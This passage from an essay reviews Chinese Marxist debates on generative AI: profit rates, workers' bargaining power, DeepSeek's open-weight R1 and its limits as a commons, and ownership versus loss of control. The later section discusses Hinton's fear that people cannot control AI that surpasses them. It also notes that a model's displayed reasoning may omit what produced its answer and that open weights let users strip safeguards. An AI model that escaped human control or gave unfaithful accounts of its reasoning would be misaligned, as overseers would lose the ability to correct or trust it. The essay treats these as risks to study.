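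Zhang Zhipeng adds that generative AI can counteract the tendency of the rate of profit to fall. Marx defined this rate as s/(c + v), where s is surplus value, c is spending on machines and materials, and v is spending on wages. A firm with c = 60, v = 40 and s = 40 has a profit rate of 40%. If it replaces half its staff with machines, so that c = 80, v = 20 and s = 20, the rate drops to 20%. Fan's view that AI creates no value suggests such a fall. But Marx also listed forces that work against it, including cheaper machinery and more surplus from each worker. If AI cut c to 50 and raised s to 30 while v stayed at 20, the rate would be about 43%. The abstract does not establish whether AI's effects are large enough to prevent the fall.

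The available evidence on workers' power gives Zhang Zhipeng limited support. Zhang Yongxue (张咏雪, 2024), in *从自动化技术到生成式人工智能*, found that technology had done little to replace either high-skilled or low-skilled workers. It had tightened employers' control over low-skilled workers but had no significant effect on their control over high-skilled workers. These results date from 2024 or earlier, when AI could do far less skilled work than it can now, so they describe the starting point better than the present.

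None of this depends on whether the software creates value or merely transfers it. A translator whose agency can do without her has lost bargaining power either way. Wen describes the conflict as one over ownership, since large models serve as public infrastructure but private companies monopolise them and collect rent for access. That fits the version of Lan's theory in which digital capital gets its income from rent. Wen expects Chinese modernisation to resolve the conflict by letting the people share the wealth from data, but says little more than Lan did about who would run the system.

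### Open models as a test of sharing

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model called R1 and let anyone download its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. This gave supporters of sharing a real case to discuss. In *以开源通用模型奠定数字社会主义的技术基石* (2025), Xi Heng (席恒) and Wang Han (王涵) see open models as the technical foundation of "digital socialism". They argue that data undermines private property because many people can use it at once, and that open code creates a "technological commons" that users may modify and pass on. In *DeepSeek破局数字资本主义* (2025), Liu Cuifeng (刘翠峰) and Huang Qiusheng (黄秋生) likewise credit the company's low costs and transparent algorithms with breaking digital capitalism's technological lock-in.

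Wang Xingfu (汪行福), another Fudan philosopher, argues more carefully in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* (2025) that DeepSeek opened a window of equal opportunity, because access means being able to afford something as well as being allowed to have it. Chinese government systems, cloud platforms and hospitals soon adopted the model. He also praises the model's efficiency and the way it shows users its reasoning before it answers.

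These gains are real, and Lan's theory helps show which matter most. A university that runs the model on its own machines can keep its students' questions out of any company's private pool. Students who use DeepSeek's own app get the same model, but DeepSeek receives their questions because it runs the service.

Releasing a model's weights, however, falls well short of sharing general data. DeepSeek did not release the texts on which it trained the model, and nobody can reconstruct them from the weights. In the earlier radish example, this would be like giving growers a program that forecasts demand while keeping the order records secret. They could use the forecasts but could not check them or build a better program from the records. The claim of transparency also needs care, since billions of numbers do not explain why a model gave a certain answer, and the reasoning the model displays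 may leave out what produced that answer.

Computing power is scarcer still. The full R1 model has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary office computer, so most schools would have to use a smaller version or rent capacity from a cloud company. Training a successor takes much more computing power. DeepSeek can also decide not to release its next model, and users of the current one would have no say in the decision. In the abstract of *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度*, Liu Weibing (刘伟兵) and Li Wenbo (李文博) (2025) fairly conclude that open-source communities resist capital's monopoly over intellect but cannot fundamentally break its control of the technology.

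The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis doubts that DeepSeek challenged the right kind of business. In *Cloud Capital vs AI* (2025), he separates AI services, which he calls a bubble waiting to burst, from "cloud capital", the networked platforms whose owners can steer behaviour and charge others for access. A free chatbot can ruin a company that sells chatbot subscriptions without weakening a shopping platform's hold on buyers and sellers. Varoufakis was too quick to dismiss AI services as a bubble, but his distinction is useful to Lan, who was always concerned with the platform that holds the data.

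Access can also fail to empower users. Ma Junfeng (马俊峰) and Zhao Haiyun (赵海蕴) credit DeepSeek with democratising knowledge, but warn in *DeepSeek的技术认知危机及其未来图景* (2025) of "pseudo-empowerment". The Nanjing students had the access they needed and still handed in invented sources.

### Ownership and loss of control

Lan came closest to discussing political risk in work that predates ChatGPT. According to *蓝江教授的国外马克思主义研究工作述评*, Lan took up Michel Foucault's idea of power that manages whole populations without disciplining each person, and argued that digital technology had given it a new shape. Data and algorithms now control life itself, and people have to look for hope from inside that control. The danger in this picture comes from those who use the system, which has no aims of its own, to govern and profit.

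Wang Xingfu takes both kinds of danger seriously. One is that politicians and technology oligarchs will use AI to rule more brutally. He points out that even the worst regimes have so far had limits, such as the deaths of their rulers, and fears that AI could remove such limits. The other danger, which he takes from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, is that people do not understand how these systems become intelligent and may be unable to control ones that surpass them. Hinton compares this to raising a tiger cub.

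Wang Xingfu concludes from this that humanity must limit AI's development, because progress is a relative good while survival is an absolute requirement, and no amount of progress can make up for extinction. The argument is strongest against people who treat the danger as negligible by definition. It is less useful for deciding how small a risk would be acceptable, or what to do if stopping development also causes deaths, for example by delaying a cure.

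Wen Xu quotes the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative, which also calls, in general terms, for AI technology to become safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. Wen wants society to keep people from being "enslaved" by large models. Both statements leave open whether the danger comes from the models themselves or from whoever runs them.

Changing a model's owner would not remove the danger that Hinton describes. If engineers cannot reliably give a model the goals they intend, a ministry's engineers will fail for the same reasons as a company's. A perfectly obedient model would be safe from Hinton's point of view, but alarming from Lan's if one firm owned it. The remedies can also conflict. Publishing a model's weights weakens a monopoly, but it lets users train away the safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

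Ownership still affects how likely people are to lose control of AI. A company that must beat its rivals to market has a reason to cut testing short, and a Marxist can explain that pressure better than someone who looks only at the software. But states face competitive pressure too. Wang Xingfu compares the contest between China and the United States to the Warring States period and observes that the 2025 Paris summit on AI pushed safety to the margins. He adds that if people can't agree on what AI is for, even a technical method for giving it the right values would have no political guarantee.

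Lan does not address loss of control in the abstract of either the ChatGPT article or the Sora article. In the 2023 abstract, people accept "castration" by revering a machine, and this would happen even if the machine had no power to resist them.
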